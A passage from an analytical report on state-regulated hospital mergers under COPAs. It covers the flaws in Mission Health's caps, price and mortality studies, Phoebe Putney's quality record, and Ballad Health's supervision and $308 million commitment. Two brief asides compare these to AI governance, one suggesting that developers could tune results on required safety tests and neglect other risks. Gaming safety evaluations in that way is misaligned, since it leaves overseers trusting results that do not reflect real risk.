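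The margin cap applied to Mission's whole system, including its physicians and its hospitals in other counties, while the cost cap applied only to inpatient and outpatient care at the merged hospital in Asheville. Mission could therefore charge more in Asheville, spend the money elsewhere in the system and comply with both caps.

Because the margin cap applied to an average, Mission could also raise prices without exceeding it by buying hospitals with low margins. In the year to September 2009, Mission Hospital had a margin of 5.1 percent, while the whole system's was 4.5 percent, partly because McDowell Hospital, one of its acquisitions, was losing money. On those figures, the system could have collected about $6 million more before its margin reached 5.1 percent. That is less than 1 percent of Mission Hospital's revenue, so buying a few small hospitals gave Mission little room to raise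 prices. Vistnes also recognized that such purchases might help a struggling rural hospital stay open.

Mission's mix of patients probably let it earn more on commercial patients without exceeding its margin cap. Medicare and Medicaid largely set their own rates, so the merger mainly threatened commercial insurers, but the cap applied to the average margin on all patients. Suppose the cap is 5 percent and a hospital only breaks even on government patients. It can earn a 10 percent margin on commercial patients if they bring in half its revenue, and about 14 percent if they bring in 35 percent. In 2010 Medicare and Medicaid accounted for about 65 percent of Mission's gross revenue, compared with about half at the hospitals whose margins helped to set its cap.

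The formula for the cost cap had a further flaw. To calculate cost per patient, the state had to add outpatient procedures to inpatient stays. It converted outpatient care into an equivalent number of inpatient cases by dividing outpatient revenue by the average revenue per inpatient case. Vistnes showed what this did with an example:

| | Before | After a 20% rise in outpatient prices |
|---|---|---|
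| Inpatient cases | 1,200 at $1,000 | 1,200 at $1,000 |
| Outpatient procedures | 800 at $500 | 800 at $600 |
| Outpatient revenue | $400,000 | $480,000 |
| Equivalent inpatient cases | 400 | 480 |
| Total cases for the cost cap | 1,600 | 1,680 |
| Total cost | $1,280,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Cost per case | $800 | $762 |

The hospital in the example treats the same patients at the same cost, but charging more for outpatient care lowers its measured cost per case by almost 5 percent, which makes it easier to comply.

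Mission's gross outpatient revenue grew 77 percent between 2004 and 2009, while its gross inpatient revenue grew 57 percent. It had also bought two hospitals, agreed to manage another and bid to manage others. Vistnes called this conduct consistent with the incentives he had identified, but offered no opinion on whether those incentives had caused it. A growing hospital system might have done the same things without caps.

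The certificate partially banned tying. Mission could not require insurers to contract with its employed physicians as a condition of contracting with its hospitals. The ban did not cover Mission's other hospitals or its outpatient services elsewhere. Vistnes understood that the same people usually negotiated the contracts for different Mission hospitals at about the same time, with some informal links between them.

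Mission also could not employ or contract exclusively with more than 20 percent of the primary care physicians in two counties. Rival hospitals feared losing referrals if Mission hired too many physicians. Vistnes recommended dropping this limit because neither hospital had employed many physicians before the merger and the limit could prevent Mission from improving care coordination.

Vistnes mainly recommended replacing the margin cap with separate caps on inpatient and outpatient price growth. They would apply only to commercial insurers and only to services the merger had affected. The state could set them by tracking prices at comparable hospitals in competitive markets, so it would not need a margin cap to allow for changes in cost. It could then consider dropping the cost cap too. Vistnes acknowledged that a narrower price cap would give Mission more reason to shift price increases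 to uncapped services, so he also wanted a broader ban on tying.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Modify COPA Agreement/Mission Health* (2011), a state senate bill, would have required officials to amend the certificate along the lines Vistnes recommended. The change to a price cap apparently never happened. FTC staff describe Mission as operating under margin and cost caps for nearly 20 years.

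### Prices while the certificates were in force

*Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers* (Garmon and Bhatt 2022, *Journal of Law and Economics*) tested how well such caps worked at Mission in North Carolina, Benefis in Montana, Palmetto in South Carolina and MaineHealth in Maine.

To measure a merger's effect, economists have to estimate what the hospital would have charged if it had not merged. Garmon and Bhatt used a method called synthetic control, which compares the merging hospital with a weighted average of other hospitals, perhaps 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another. Economists choose the weights so that the average resembles the merging hospital before the merger. If the hospital's prices later rise above the average, they treat the gap as the effect of the merger. According to Chun and colleagues, Garmon and Bhatt built the comparison for each merger from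 other hospital systems in the same state.

The price gap between a merged hospital and its comparison group reflects the combined effect of the merger and the certificate. If there is no gap, the cap may have offset the hospital's new market power, or the merger may have added too little market power to affect prices.

Prices also have to be estimated. In the earlier versions of their research presented at the FTC's workshop, Garmon and Bhatt used the cost reports hospitals file with Medicare. These reports show revenue after discounts, so economists can subtract Medicare's payments and divide the rest by the number of other inpatients, adjusted for how complex their cases were. Garmon had compared the method's estimates with insurers' records of actual payments and found them accurate in most cases. The method does not cover outpatient prices, and it can mislead if the share of patients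 on Medicaid changes much.

The table gives the results as FTC staff reported them.

| Hospital | Caps | Local competitors | Price change relative to similar hospitals while the certificate was in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefis, Great Falls | Revenue | None | Closely tracked them |
| Palmetto, Columbia | Rates and revenue until 2003 | Several | No greater increase |
| Mission, Asheville | Margin and cost | None | Up about 25% on average |
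| Southern Maine Medical Center | Margin, with required cuts in expenses | Some | Up 8–13%, not statistically significant |
| Maine Medical Center, MaineHealth's flagship | None | Some | Up 38% |

Garmon told the workshop that Benefis's prices were about 50 percent higher in 2005 than in 1995, but prices rose about as much in Billings and Missoula, the two other comparable Montana cities, each of which still had two competing hospitals. Because an unusual event at one of those four hospitals could have distorted the result, he repeated the analysis with nine large Montana hospitals, and again with two-hospital cities elsewhere in the region, such as Fargo and Bismarck. Benefis's prices also moved in line with prices in those groups while the state was supervising it.

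Palmetto's prices rose about 80 percent in its first decade, and prices at many similar hospitals rose by comparable amounts. Bhatt compared Palmetto with six groups of hospitals and found a significant difference from only one, a group of two hospitals whose prices had risen faster.

Mission's average increase of 25 percent covers the period through 2015, and large increases several years into that period account for most of it. Tran and Rena Schwarz had also studied Mission, using data from 1996 to 2008, and found that its prices had risen at least 20 percent more than those of comparison hospitals. The two studies probably relied on similar cost data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the data were independent.

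Tran's result depended on which hospitals she compared Mission with. The price increase was significant against most groups, but not against the hospitals that the state used as a benchmark. The state's group included hospitals that might have merged, while Tran's preferred groups excluded hospitals that had merged locally. If mergers had raised prices in the benchmark group too, Mission's increase would have looked normal by comparison.

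Tran noted that the state's monitor had found Mission in compliance, and she thought this was consistent with her results. According to the *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures*, accountants also checked Mission against the certificate's terms for the year to September 2011, using procedures that Mission and two state departments had agreed on. But a hospital can comply with a margin cap and still raise its prices sharply. Kip Sturgis, the state attorney who oversaw the certificate from beginning to end, told the workshop, "we thought we had done a pretty good job, until I saw Lien's work." He said that in hindsight he would have tied managers' pay to controlling costs.

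In Maine, the state capped the margin at Southern Maine Medical Center, which MaineHealth bought in 2009. It set no conditions for Maine Medical Center, the system's much better-known hospital about 20 miles away in Portland. Prices rose 38 percent at the uncapped hospital and 8 to 13 percent at the capped one. Garmon and Bhatt suggested that MaineHealth had used market power from the purchase to raise prices at the uncapped hospital, but said its other acquisitions may have contributed. Ordinary variation could explain the smaller increase at the capped hospital, though that increase may also have been real.

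### A conflicting summary of the results

Chun and colleagues summarize the article differently, writing that Garmon and Bhatt "do not find much evidence of price increases while contracts are active," but find significant increases for some mergers afterward. The first part is misleading, because Garmon and Bhatt state in their abstract that two of the four certificates were poorly designed and allowed the hospitals to evade regulation and raise prices while the regulation was in force. Given the results above, those two must be Mission's and MaineHealth's.

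The summary by Chun and colleagues fits Benefis, Palmetto and the capped hospital in Maine, but not the full article. It would also have fairly described *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Prices* (Garmon and Bhatt, 2019), an earlier version of the research that covered only Benefis and Palmetto. Mission's prices rose while the state was supervising it and finding it in compliance, so a state that relied on the summary might wrongly conclude that any cap will work as long as supervision continues.

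### What a well-designed cap can do

Garmon and Bhatt conclude that regulation, "if properly designed," can hold prices down even where hospitals have no competitors. Their best evidence is Benefis, whose revenue cap blocked the main way around a margin cap, which is to inflate costs and raise prices to match. In the earlier example, a hospital that let its costs rise to 120 could make a profit of 6.3 under the 5 percent margin cap by raising its prices, but would lose 14.7 if its revenue were capped at 105.3.

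The Maine results show that a cap's effect depends on more than its type. Southern Maine Medical Center had a margin cap, as Mission did, but its prices rose much less. The state had also told it to reduce expenses, which may have kept it from inflating its costs. Or MaineHealth may have had little need to raise prices there when it could raise them in Portland. Either way, the state's mistake was to cap one hospital in a system that negotiated for several. An AI safety agreement that covered only some of a developer's models would leave a similar gap.

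Palmetto is weaker evidence for good design. The merged hospitals treated about 60 percent of the city's inpatients, and two nearby competitors treated the rest. When Palmetto applied for the certificate, it told the state that these competitors would limit its market power. In 2003 the state dropped the specific price conditions, keeping only the right to set a ceiling if Palmetto's margins rose unexpectedly. Palmetto's prices still rose no faster than those of similar hospitals. The threat of a ceiling may have helped, but competition could explain the result equally well.

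The evidence that a cap can hold down a monopoly's prices therefore comes mainly from Benefis. This one success shows that it is possible, and Garmon and Bhatt claim no more than that. It does not show how often a state will choose the right cap. It also does not show whether total spending stayed under control, because their price studies did not measure the number of procedures.

Vistnes told the workshop that he was a skeptic and was surprised that the early price results were fairly favorable. He also argued that even a weak certificate may be better than an unregulated merger. In the 1990s, when states approved most of the certificates in these studies, federal enforcers had great difficulty blocking hospital mergers in court. Because enforcers had become better at blocking them, he thought states should normally let them try first and regulate only if they failed.

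Mark Callister, the attorney Montana hired to oversee Benefis, was also cautious, even though the certificate he oversaw was the most successful of the four. He warned that regulations can become obsolete and less effective, and that state officials end up refereeing disputes between competitors and face considerable political pressure.

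## Quality and staffing under price caps

A hospital whose prices are capped can still lower the quality of its care, by leaving jobs unfilled or delaying equipment replacement, and keep the savings. Competition normally limits this, because patients and their doctors can choose another hospital. A COPA often removes the competitor while capping prices.

Garmon and Kmitch (2017), in *Hospital Mergers and Antitrust Immunity*, explain why combining a merger with a price cap weakens a hospital's financial incentive to improve care. A hospital that improves its care can usually charge more or win patients from rivals. It rarely attracts people who would otherwise have gone without care, since most insured people go to a hospital when they need one. A price cap stops the hospital from charging more, and a merger with its only rival leaves no competitor to win patients from.

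### A model of price and quality

Chun and colleagues put this argument into a simple model, which they took from a 2006 paper by the economist Martin Gaynor. A hospital chooses its price *p* and its quality *z* to maximize its profit:

profit = *q*(*p*, *z*) × (*p* − *c* − *dz*)

Here *q* is the number of patients, *c* is the base cost of treating one patient, and *d* is what each unit of quality adds to that cost. The number of patients rises by *e* percent when quality improves by 1 percent and falls by *k* percent when the price rises by 1 percent.

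Suppose the state caps the price at *P*, and the hospital would charge more if it could. The hospital then has only quality left to choose. Each extra unit of quality costs it *d* for every patient, but also brings in new patients who each earn it *P* − *c* − *dz*. It improves quality until the extra cost equals the extra profit, which happens at

*z* = [*e*/(1 + *e*)] × (*P* − *c*)/*d*

The hospital spends a fixed share of the gap between its price and its base cost on quality. The share is *e*/(1 + *e*), so it shrinks when patients respond less to quality.

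Let *c* = 8, *d* = 1 and *e* = 0.5. The hospital then spends a third of the gap between the price and *c* on quality. At a price of 12, the gap is 4 and quality is 1.33. If the state cuts the price to 11, quality falls to 1.00. If a merger also lowers *e* to 0.3, because patients have fewer places to go, quality falls to 0.69, about half its original level.

Without a cap, the hospital chooses the price too. The solution is then *p* = *ck*/(*k* − *e* − 1) and *z* = (*c*/*d*) × *e*/(*k* − *e* − 1). A merger lowers both *k* and *e*, and the effect on quality depends on which falls further:

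| Situation | *k* | *e* | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 4.5 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 1.33 |
| After, no cap, price response falls a little | 3.5 | 0.3 | 12.7 | 1.09 |
| After, no cap, price response falls a lot | 3.0 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| After, price capped at 12 | – | 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.92 |
| After, price capped at 11 | – | 0.3 | 11.0 | 0.69 |

An uncapped hospital with more market power raises its price and earns more on each patient, so it has more to gain from attracting another. In the third row, this effect is large enough to raise quality, but a cap blocks it. Even a cap that only holds the price at its old level lowers quality in this example, from 1.33 to 0.92.

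The model therefore predicts that, among mergers with binding price caps, quality will be worst where the caps are tightest. It makes no clear prediction for unregulated mergers.

The model assumes that hospitals maximize profit, although most COPA hospitals are nonprofits. It also covers only a price cap. A margin cap has almost the opposite effect, since the hospital can raise its prices to pay for better care.

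### Prices and deaths after regulated and unregulated mergers

Chun and colleagues tested the predictions with hospital data from 1996 to 2022. They compared 39 hospitals in seven regulated mergers with 166 hospitals in 44 mergers that went ahead without conditions. The regulated mergers were Palmetto, MaineHealth, Phoebe Putney, Cabell Huntington, Ballad, Hendrick and Shannon. The unregulated mergers took place in states that have had a COPA law, but before the law passed or after its repeal.

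The COPA mergers took place in more concentrated markets than the unregulated mergers. To make the groups comparable, Chun and colleagues sorted the hospitals into bins by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) after the merger and by how much the merger had raised it. They gave more weight to unregulated hospitals in the bins where COPA hospitals were common. This raised the average HHI for the unregulated mergers to 3,185, close to the COPA average.

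They also estimated what would have happened without the mergers. Using data from 266 hospitals that never merged and the merging hospitals' own pre-merger records, they predicted each merged hospital's prices and death rates for the four years after its merger, then subtracted the predictions from the actual figures.

The main measure of quality is 30-day mortality, the share of Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia who die within 30 days. The table gives the average effects, with mortality in percentage points.

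| Outcome | COPA mergers | Unregulated mergers | Difference | Significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient price | −7.3% | +6.0% | −13.3 points | Yes |
| Cost per patient | −2.5% | −1.3% | −1.2 points | No |
| 30-day mortality, all three conditions | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 | No |
| Heart attack | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.9 | Yes |
| Heart failure | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 | No |

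The difference in prices was large. COPA hospitals charged less than predicted for hospitals that had not merged, while hospitals in unregulated mergers charged more. Mortality at the COPA hospitals initially averaged 13.8 percent, so a 0.8-percentage-point increase means about 146 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 138. But mortality also rose after unregulated mergers, and chance could explain the overall difference between the two groups.

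Chun and colleagues then looked only at the more concentrated markets, with 25 COPA hospitals and 69 others. In these markets, mortality rose 1.0 point after COPA mergers and 0.5 points after unregulated ones, a significant difference. This fits the theory, since a cap should bind harder where a merger creates more market power. The price difference was slightly smaller in these markets, at 11.1 points, though the theory implies it should have been larger. The estimates are too imprecise to draw a firm conclusion from that.

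### Problems with the mortality evidence

The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and nobody seems to have published a reply. Its biggest weakness is that the mortality result is based on few mergers. The mortality data begin in 2008, so they miss Palmetto's 1998 merger and include only one year before MaineHealth's merger in 2009. That leaves six mergers at most, and hospitals in the same merger share managers and often a region, so the 39 hospitals provide much less information than 39 independent hospitals would.

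The pandemic also complicates the comparison. The Ballad and Cabell Huntington mergers took place in 2018, so three of their four years of post-merger data fall between 2020 and 2022. The Texas hospitals merged in 2020, and all their post-merger data come from the pandemic. The method adjusts for changes that affected hospitals everywhere, but not for the pandemic being worse in some regions than others. The average COPA hospital was in a county of about 94,000 people, while the average hospital that never merged was in a county of 1.1 million, so mortality may have changed differently in those places for reasons unrelated to mergers.

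These four mergers also fit the model best, because the states limited prices or reviewed rates directly. MaineHealth had a margin cap at one hospital and no conditions at its flagship, and Phoebe Putney had no certificate. Excluding the pandemic years would leave little evidence on price caps and mortality.

The death rates also lag. Medicare calculates each one from three years of data, so a rate published soon after a merger includes patients treated before it. This probably makes any real effect look smaller at first.

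The death rates are a limited measure of the cap's effect because they cover only Medicare patients, while a COPA mainly limits what commercial insurers pay. The cap can still affect Medicare patients indirectly, because they share wards and staff with everyone else and a hospital can't easily give one group worse care. Medicare's fixed prices might also explain why mortality rose after unregulated mergers, since those hospitals had lost a competitor and, like hospitals under a COPA, could not raise prices for these patients.

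Chun and colleagues measured concentration among hospitals within 25 miles, then repeated the analysis using 15 and 30 miles. The extra mortality after COPA mergers was 0.1 points with the 15-mile radius and 0.6 points with the 30-mile radius. Only the 30-mile result was significant. The differences for heart attack and heart failure were significant at all three distances, so they are more robust.

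Readmission rates, the share of patients who return to a hospital within 30 days, do not support the theory. They changed little after COPA mergers, and pneumonia readmission rates fell relative to those at hospitals in unregulated mergers. But these data look doubtful, because the average starting rate was 5.4 percent at COPA hospitals and 15.5 percent at the unregulated ones, a gap that seems too wide to be real.

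### The link between price and mortality

The model predicts that tighter caps lead to more deaths. Chun and colleagues also tested this prediction and found that the COPA hospitals with the largest price reductions had the largest increases in mortality. They found no significant relationship between price changes and mortality among unregulated mergers. This is a better test of the theory than the averages, because a general decline in small-town hospitals would not by itself produce such a pattern.

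The size of the relationship is hard to interpret. Chun and colleagues write that each percentage point of lower price growth goes with a 0.83-point increase in mortality. At that rate, the average price reduction of 7.3 percent would add about 6 points to mortality, but the average increase was only 0.8. This reading also doesn't fit their graph, where the price axis runs only from −2 to 1. If one unit on the axis means 100 percent, the average price reduction would add only about 0.06 points, less than a tenth of the increase they found. The negative direction may well be right, but a state can't use the published slope to estimate how many deaths a tighter cap would cause.

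The pattern could also have other causes. A hospital in decline may lose both its bargaining power with insurers and its best staff. Chun and colleagues argue that their results cannot be explained by states approving the mergers with the largest potential cost savings, but this does not rule out the possibility that some of these hospitals were already getting worse.

### Comparing the savings with the deaths

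Chun and colleagues estimate that COPAs reduced spending by $551 million a year and caused deaths that they value at $575 million a year, using what they call a conservative figure of $2.5 million per life. They conclude from these totals that COPAs are "poor substitutes for federal antitrust scrutiny."

The formulas in their fourth footnote show that the totals use different comparisons. The saving is based on the 13.3-point price difference between COPA mergers and unregulated mergers. The deaths are based on the full effect of COPA mergers on mortality, compared with no merger. The saving therefore comes from avoiding the price increases of an unregulated merger, but the death total includes deaths that an unregulated merger might have caused anyway.

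Scaling the published totals in proportion to the average effects gives a rough idea of what consistent comparisons would show:

| Comparison | Annual saving | Annual cost of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $551 million | $575 million |
| COPA merger against no merger | about $300 million | $575 million |
| COPA merger against unregulated merger | $551 million | about $215 million |

The answer depends on what would have happened without the certificate. If the FTC would have blocked the merger, the COPA looks worse than Chun and colleagues report, since the dollar value placed on the deaths was almost twice what patients and insurers saved. If the merger would have gone ahead anyway, the COPA looks better than no regulation, which is close to Vistnes's view that a weak certificate may be better than an unregulated merger.

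Chun and colleagues are asking about a substitute for antitrust enforcement, so a comparison with no merger is the right one for their conclusion. But it is less reliable than a comparison between two groups of merged hospitals, because it depends on hospitals in much larger counties, none of which ever merged. Errors from relying on those hospitals partly cancel out when both groups have merged.

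The third row is uncertain too. The $215 million estimate depends on whether the 0.3-point difference in mortality is real and on how many patients had each condition. Even in that row, the deaths would cost more than the saving if a life were valued at more than about $6.4 million. The calculation also omits deaths from other conditions and savings on outpatient care. Lower prices are partly a transfer from the hospital to insurers and patients, whereas a death is a loss with no offsetting gain.

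Both published totals also seem large for 39 hospitals that averaged 133 beds. At the average price, the saving implies about 10,000 non-Medicare admissions per hospital each year, or 28 a day. The death total implies more than 700 Medicare patients with just three conditions per hospital each year. Medicare pools three years of patients to calculate the death rates, and the footnote does not mention dividing by three. If Chun and colleagues used the pooled counts as annual ones, the deaths would cost about $190 million a year, less than the saving in either row of consistent figures. The dollar comparison is too unreliable to judge COPAs by.

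### Staffing and wages

Chun and colleagues also found that COPA hospitals cut far more jobs than hospitals in unregulated mergers:

| Staff | Jobs, COPA | Jobs, unregulated | Average hourly wage, COPA | Average hourly wage, unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff counted | −26.2% | −10.1% | +8.1% | +1.7% |
| Blue-collar | −27.2% | −10.4% | +3.4% | +1.6% |
| White-collar | −32.6% | −16.8% | +10.3% | +0.3% |
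| Nursing and pharmacy | +0.8% | −7.2% | −2.3% | +3.9% |

The blue-collar group includes cleaners, cooks, laundry workers and maintenance staff. The white-collar group consists mostly of administrators but also includes social workers. Chun and colleagues suggest that cutting these jobs may have contributed to the deaths by making wards dirtier, meals poorer and care less well coordinated. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

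The table's "nursing" category covers only nursing administration, so it leaves out most bedside nurses, the workers who matter most for this question. The small change in that row therefore does not show whether COPA hospitals protected nursing care or cut it.

The cuts also had surprisingly little effect on costs. In the model, a hospital lowers quality to spend less on each patient, but cost per patient at COPA hospitals fell only 2.5 percent, a change that chance could explain. The merged systems may have moved administrative jobs to a head office or hired contractors for cleaning and meals, in which case the job figures would exaggerate how much work the hospitals stopped doing.

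The hospitals' average wages could have risen without any raises. Suppose a hospital office has ten clerks earning $20 an hour and five managers earning $50, for an average of $30. If the hospital lays off four clerks and keeps everyone else's pay the same, the average rises 12 percent, to $33.64. Chun and colleagues themselves think changes in the workforce may explain the wage increase.

Setzler (2025) studied nearly 150 mergers between hospitals in the same market that greatly increased concentration. He found that wages, employment and the number of patients fell, while prices and patient mortality rose. He estimated that an analysis that ignored the merged hospitals' power over workers would underpredict the harm to patients.

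His wage result agrees with the study of nurses and pharmacy workers that FTC staff cited against certificates. In Chun and colleagues' data, wages in nursing administration and pharmacy fell by 6.2 points at COPA hospitals relative to unregulated ones. The 8.1 percent increase in the average wage is therefore weak evidence that COPAs protect workers from a dominant employer.

### Quality at Phoebe Putney

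The most detailed study of a single merger concerns Phoebe Putney, which in December 2011 bought Palmyra Medical Center, the only other hospital in Albany, Georgia. Phoebe Putney had no certificate, but the case resembles a COPA because a county hospital authority owned its main hospital and could limit its prices to what would cover operating costs and reasonable reserves.

Garmon and Kmitch compared Phoebe Putney with other hospitals in Georgia that belonged to hospital authorities and had not merged. They used Medicare's quality measures from before and after the merger. The later death rates cover mid-2012 to mid-2015, and the later patient ratings cover 2015:

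| Measure | Change at Phoebe Putney | Change at comparison hospitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | +8.3 points | +3.9 | +4.4 |
| Heart failure deaths | −0.4 | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| Heart attack deaths | −1.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Patients rating the hospital 9 or 10 out of 10 | −5.0 | +6.0 | −11.0 |

Readmissions for all three conditions also got worse relative to the comparison hospitals. Garmon and Kmitch's 2018 journal version reports a significant reduction in quality across many measures. Both economists did the research while working at the FTC, which had fought the merger.

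Phoebe Putney's pneumonia death rate rose from 11.9 to 20.2 percent. The national rate also rose, from 11.9 to 16.3 percent, so about half of Phoebe Putney's increase probably had nothing to do with the merger. The increase also conflicts with the results of Chun and colleagues, who found more deaths from heart attack and heart failure, but not from pneumonia, after COPA mergers than after unregulated ones. Different comparison groups may explain some of the conflict, but it is still hard to say which patients are at risk.

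It is also unclear whether a price cap caused the decline. The merged hospital's price jumped in 2012 to 43 percent above that of similar hospitals, then fell back to about 3 percent above. Garmon and Kmitch think the jump mostly came from moving Palmyra's patients onto Phoebe Putney's more expensive contracts. The authority may have forced prices down afterward, but the Supreme Court had just revived the FTC's case, which gave the hospital another reason to keep prices down. The FTC maintained that the authority was not an effective regulator.

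The timing also fits the theory poorly. Deaths in the hospital began to rise in 2011, after the announcement but mostly before the purchase closed. Garmon and Kmitch suggest that litigation and preparations for the merger may have distracted the staff. Managers who expected to lose their only competitor might also have reduced their efforts before the deal was complete.

By 2013, in-hospital death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia were moving back toward normal, while accidental punctures and cuts during treatment kept increasing. Medicare's bonus program uses death rates for those three conditions directly, but includes accidental injuries only as part of a broader safety score. Garmon and Kmitch suggest that this gave the hospital a stronger reason to lower the death rates than to prevent the injuries. If an agreement required AI developers to pass certain safety tests,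 they could similarly improve their results on those tests and neglect other risks.

### Evidence from other mergers

Few studies measure quality after a COPA merger. Garmon and Bhatt had quality data for only one of the four mergers in their article. Studies of ordinary hospital mergers are more common but reach different conclusions. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* compared 246 hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 others. Patients' reported experience got slightly worse, but mortality and readmissions did not change significantly. Unlike Setzler's mergers, these acquisitions did not all join close rivals, so both results may be right.

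Penn LDI's *From Secret Health Care Prices to Too Much Information* reports that Mark Pauly and Lawton Robert Burns of the University of Pennsylvania also concluded in a 2025 paper that mergers are unlikely to improve quality. Their conclusion weakens the case of hospitals that promise better care in their applications, though the evidence that care gets worse is mixed.

Dialysis clinics are a closer parallel to a price-capped hospital because regulation strictly limits their prices. Chun and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Wollmann, who found that mergers between dialysis clinics increased mortality. He argued that the clinics lowered quality because they could not use their market power to raise prices. His finding supports the model with evidence from mergers that were not covered by COPAs.

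In *Mergers and Quality Provision in Healthcare*, Chatterji, Ho and Li (2025) found that inspectors recorded fewer deficiencies, mainly fewer minor ones, after nursing homes merged. Staff also spent fewer hours on direct care, and residents' health did not change meaningfully. They interpret this as better compliance with regulations rather than better care. A state that judged a COPA hospital by its inspection record could likewise mistake better compliance for better care.

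States have also imposed conditions on mergers without COPAs through consent decrees, which settle a state attorney general's challenge to a merger. Chun and colleagues examined five decrees covering 19 hospitals. Only the Massachusetts decree, for Beth Israel Lahey Health, capped price growth. The other four required hospitals to negotiate with insurers in good faith, sometimes with outside review or binding arbitration. Two Pennsylvania decrees also required the buyer to keep a hospital open for eight years.

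Mortality fell by 0.4 points after these mergers, and prices did not change significantly. State conditions therefore don't always come with more deaths. But the average HHI in these markets was only 1,335, less than half the COPA average, so most of the hospitals still had competitors.

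## State supervision of Ballad Health

Ballad Health runs 20 hospitals on both sides of the Tennessee-Virginia border. It is the only hospital option for most of the 1.1 million people in its 29 counties, according to KFF Health News' *Ballad Health's Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar*. The two states supervise it under separate agreements, and both publish annual reports on its performance. These reports make Ballad the best-documented case of what officials check after a merger, what they excuse, and how much a good grade depends on results.

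### The merger and the reasons for approving it

Mountain States Health Alliance and Wellmont Health System were the two largest hospital systems in northeastern Tennessee. In 2015 Virginia passed a law allowing cooperative agreements in its southwestern counties, and Tennessee amended its 1993 COPA law. The two systems applied to merge in February 2016. FTC staff filed objections with both states in 2016 and 2017, arguing, as they usually do, that conditions on the merger could not replace the lost competition. Tennessee approved the merger in September 2017 and Virginia in October. Tennessee issued the certificate on January 31, 2018, and they became Ballad Health.

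The applicants said that merging would cut duplication, and that the savings would sustain their rural hospitals and pay for new services. According to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026), officials agreed because small rural hospitals in the region had few patients, low payment rates and trouble recruiting staff, which made them increasingly likely to close. The department wanted to protect the public from a monopoly's usual effects and guarantee investment in the region's health.

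Virginia's reasons were similar. The Virginia Department of Health's *Virginia State Health Commissioner's Annual Decision Regarding the Ballad Health Cooperative Agreement* (2026) lists long journeys to care, poor public health, high rates of substance misuse and a weak local economy. The commissioner also wanted health care providers to work together more closely and try new ways of paying for care. Both states thus approved the merger largely to fund rural hospitals and public health, and this purpose shaped what they later measured.

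### Who checks what

Tennessee's terms of certification are the main rulebook, and several offices share the work of enforcing them:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Tennessee's health department | Approves spending plans, waivers and closures of services; decides each year whether the public still benefits |
| Tennessee's attorney general | Had to agree to the certificate; signs some major decisions jointly with the department |
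| COPA monitor, a state appointee | Checks Ballad's compliance and recommends a score |
| Local advisory council | Held yearly public hearings from 2019 to 2021 |
| Ballad's own compliance office | Reports to both states and handles many complaints first |
| Virginia's health commissioner | Checks 49 conditions and issues a separate annual decision |

The review takes most of a year. For fiscal 2025, which ended in June, Ballad filed its annual report in October, the Tennessee monitor reported in February 2026, and the two states published their findings in April and May.

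Much of the supervision consists of checking figures that Ballad supplies. Ballad tests its prices against the limits every year and sends the results to the monitor. Its internal auditors examine the required spending, and the two states' monitors then meet the auditors, review their papers and trace the amounts. The monitors sometimes reject a figure. In the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026), the monitor, Joseph Landsman, disallowed $917,720 of behavioral health spending because Ballad had asked to increase the budget after the year ended.

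Residents have less access to the process. The health department generally forwards complaints to Ballad's compliance officer, and the monitor decides whether to investigate formally. State law keeps the complaints confidential, so the department does not publish a summary of them. State rules require a public hearing only every three years. Landsman scheduled three listening sessions with randomly chosen patients in November 2025, but no one attended.

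Virginia assigns two full-time employees to supervise Ballad. A technical panel advises the commissioner on quality measures, and its members include Ballad's chief medical and financial officers. A separate council of state officials stopped meeting during the pandemic and did not resume until December 2024.

Virginia's annual review goes through Ballad's 49 conditions one by one instead of giving it a score, because the commissioner reasoned in 2017 that the merger's benefits would probably outweigh the harm if Ballad met them. Some conditions no longer require anything. One applied only before the merger, and another, which required Ballad to keep hospitals open for five years, expired in 2023. For prices, Virginia requires Ballad to follow Tennessee's terms.

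### Price limits

Tennessee limits both Ballad's list prices and what it may collect under its contracts with insurers. Ballad can change its list prices as it likes, but the total increase since the merger may not exceed a cumulative adjustment for inflation. Because the limit is cumulative, Ballad can carry unused increases into later years. If the adjustment is 3 percent a year for three years, the limit is about 9.3 percent in total. Ballad could then raise its list prices by 1 percent in each of the first two years and by 7.1 percent in the third without exceeding the limit.

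Ballad asked Tennessee in 2022 to suspend the cap temporarily. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage* web page records that the department and the attorney general replied that December, but not what they decided. The monitor found Ballad within its price limits in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

Ballad must also negotiate with insurers in good faith. Talks with Cigna began in 2023, but the two sides still had no agreement on Cigna's commercial and Medicare Advantage plans in mid-2025. The Virginia Department of Health found no sign of bad faith.

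None of this shows how the merger affected prices. Mission Health also complied with its certificate, but its prices rose about 25 percent more than those of similar hospitals. Chun and colleagues found lower prices on average after COPA mergers, but Ballad was only one of the seven they studied. In 2019 the FTC ordered Ballad and several insurers to supply data for its own study of the merger's effects, but it had not finished the study by April 2026.

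### The $308 million commitment

Ballad promised to spend $308 million over ten years on six plans for the region's health. Only new spending counts. Ballad must first spend about $101 million a year on the same activities, roughly what the two systems spent before the merger. This keeps it from cutting an old program and presenting the money as a new investment. Virginia's figures show the position in June 2025, after seven of the ten years:

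| Plan | Ten-year commitment | Spent so far | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral health | $85.0 million | $44.7 million | $40.3 million |
| Research and medical education | $85.0 million | $57.2 million | $27.8 million |
| Population health | $75.0 million | $61.4 million | $13.6 million |
| Rural health | $28.0 million | $52.5 million | None |
| Children's health | $27.0 million | $34.9 million | None |
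| Sharing of medical records | $8.0 million | $6.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Total | $308.0 million | $257.2 million | $83.3 million |

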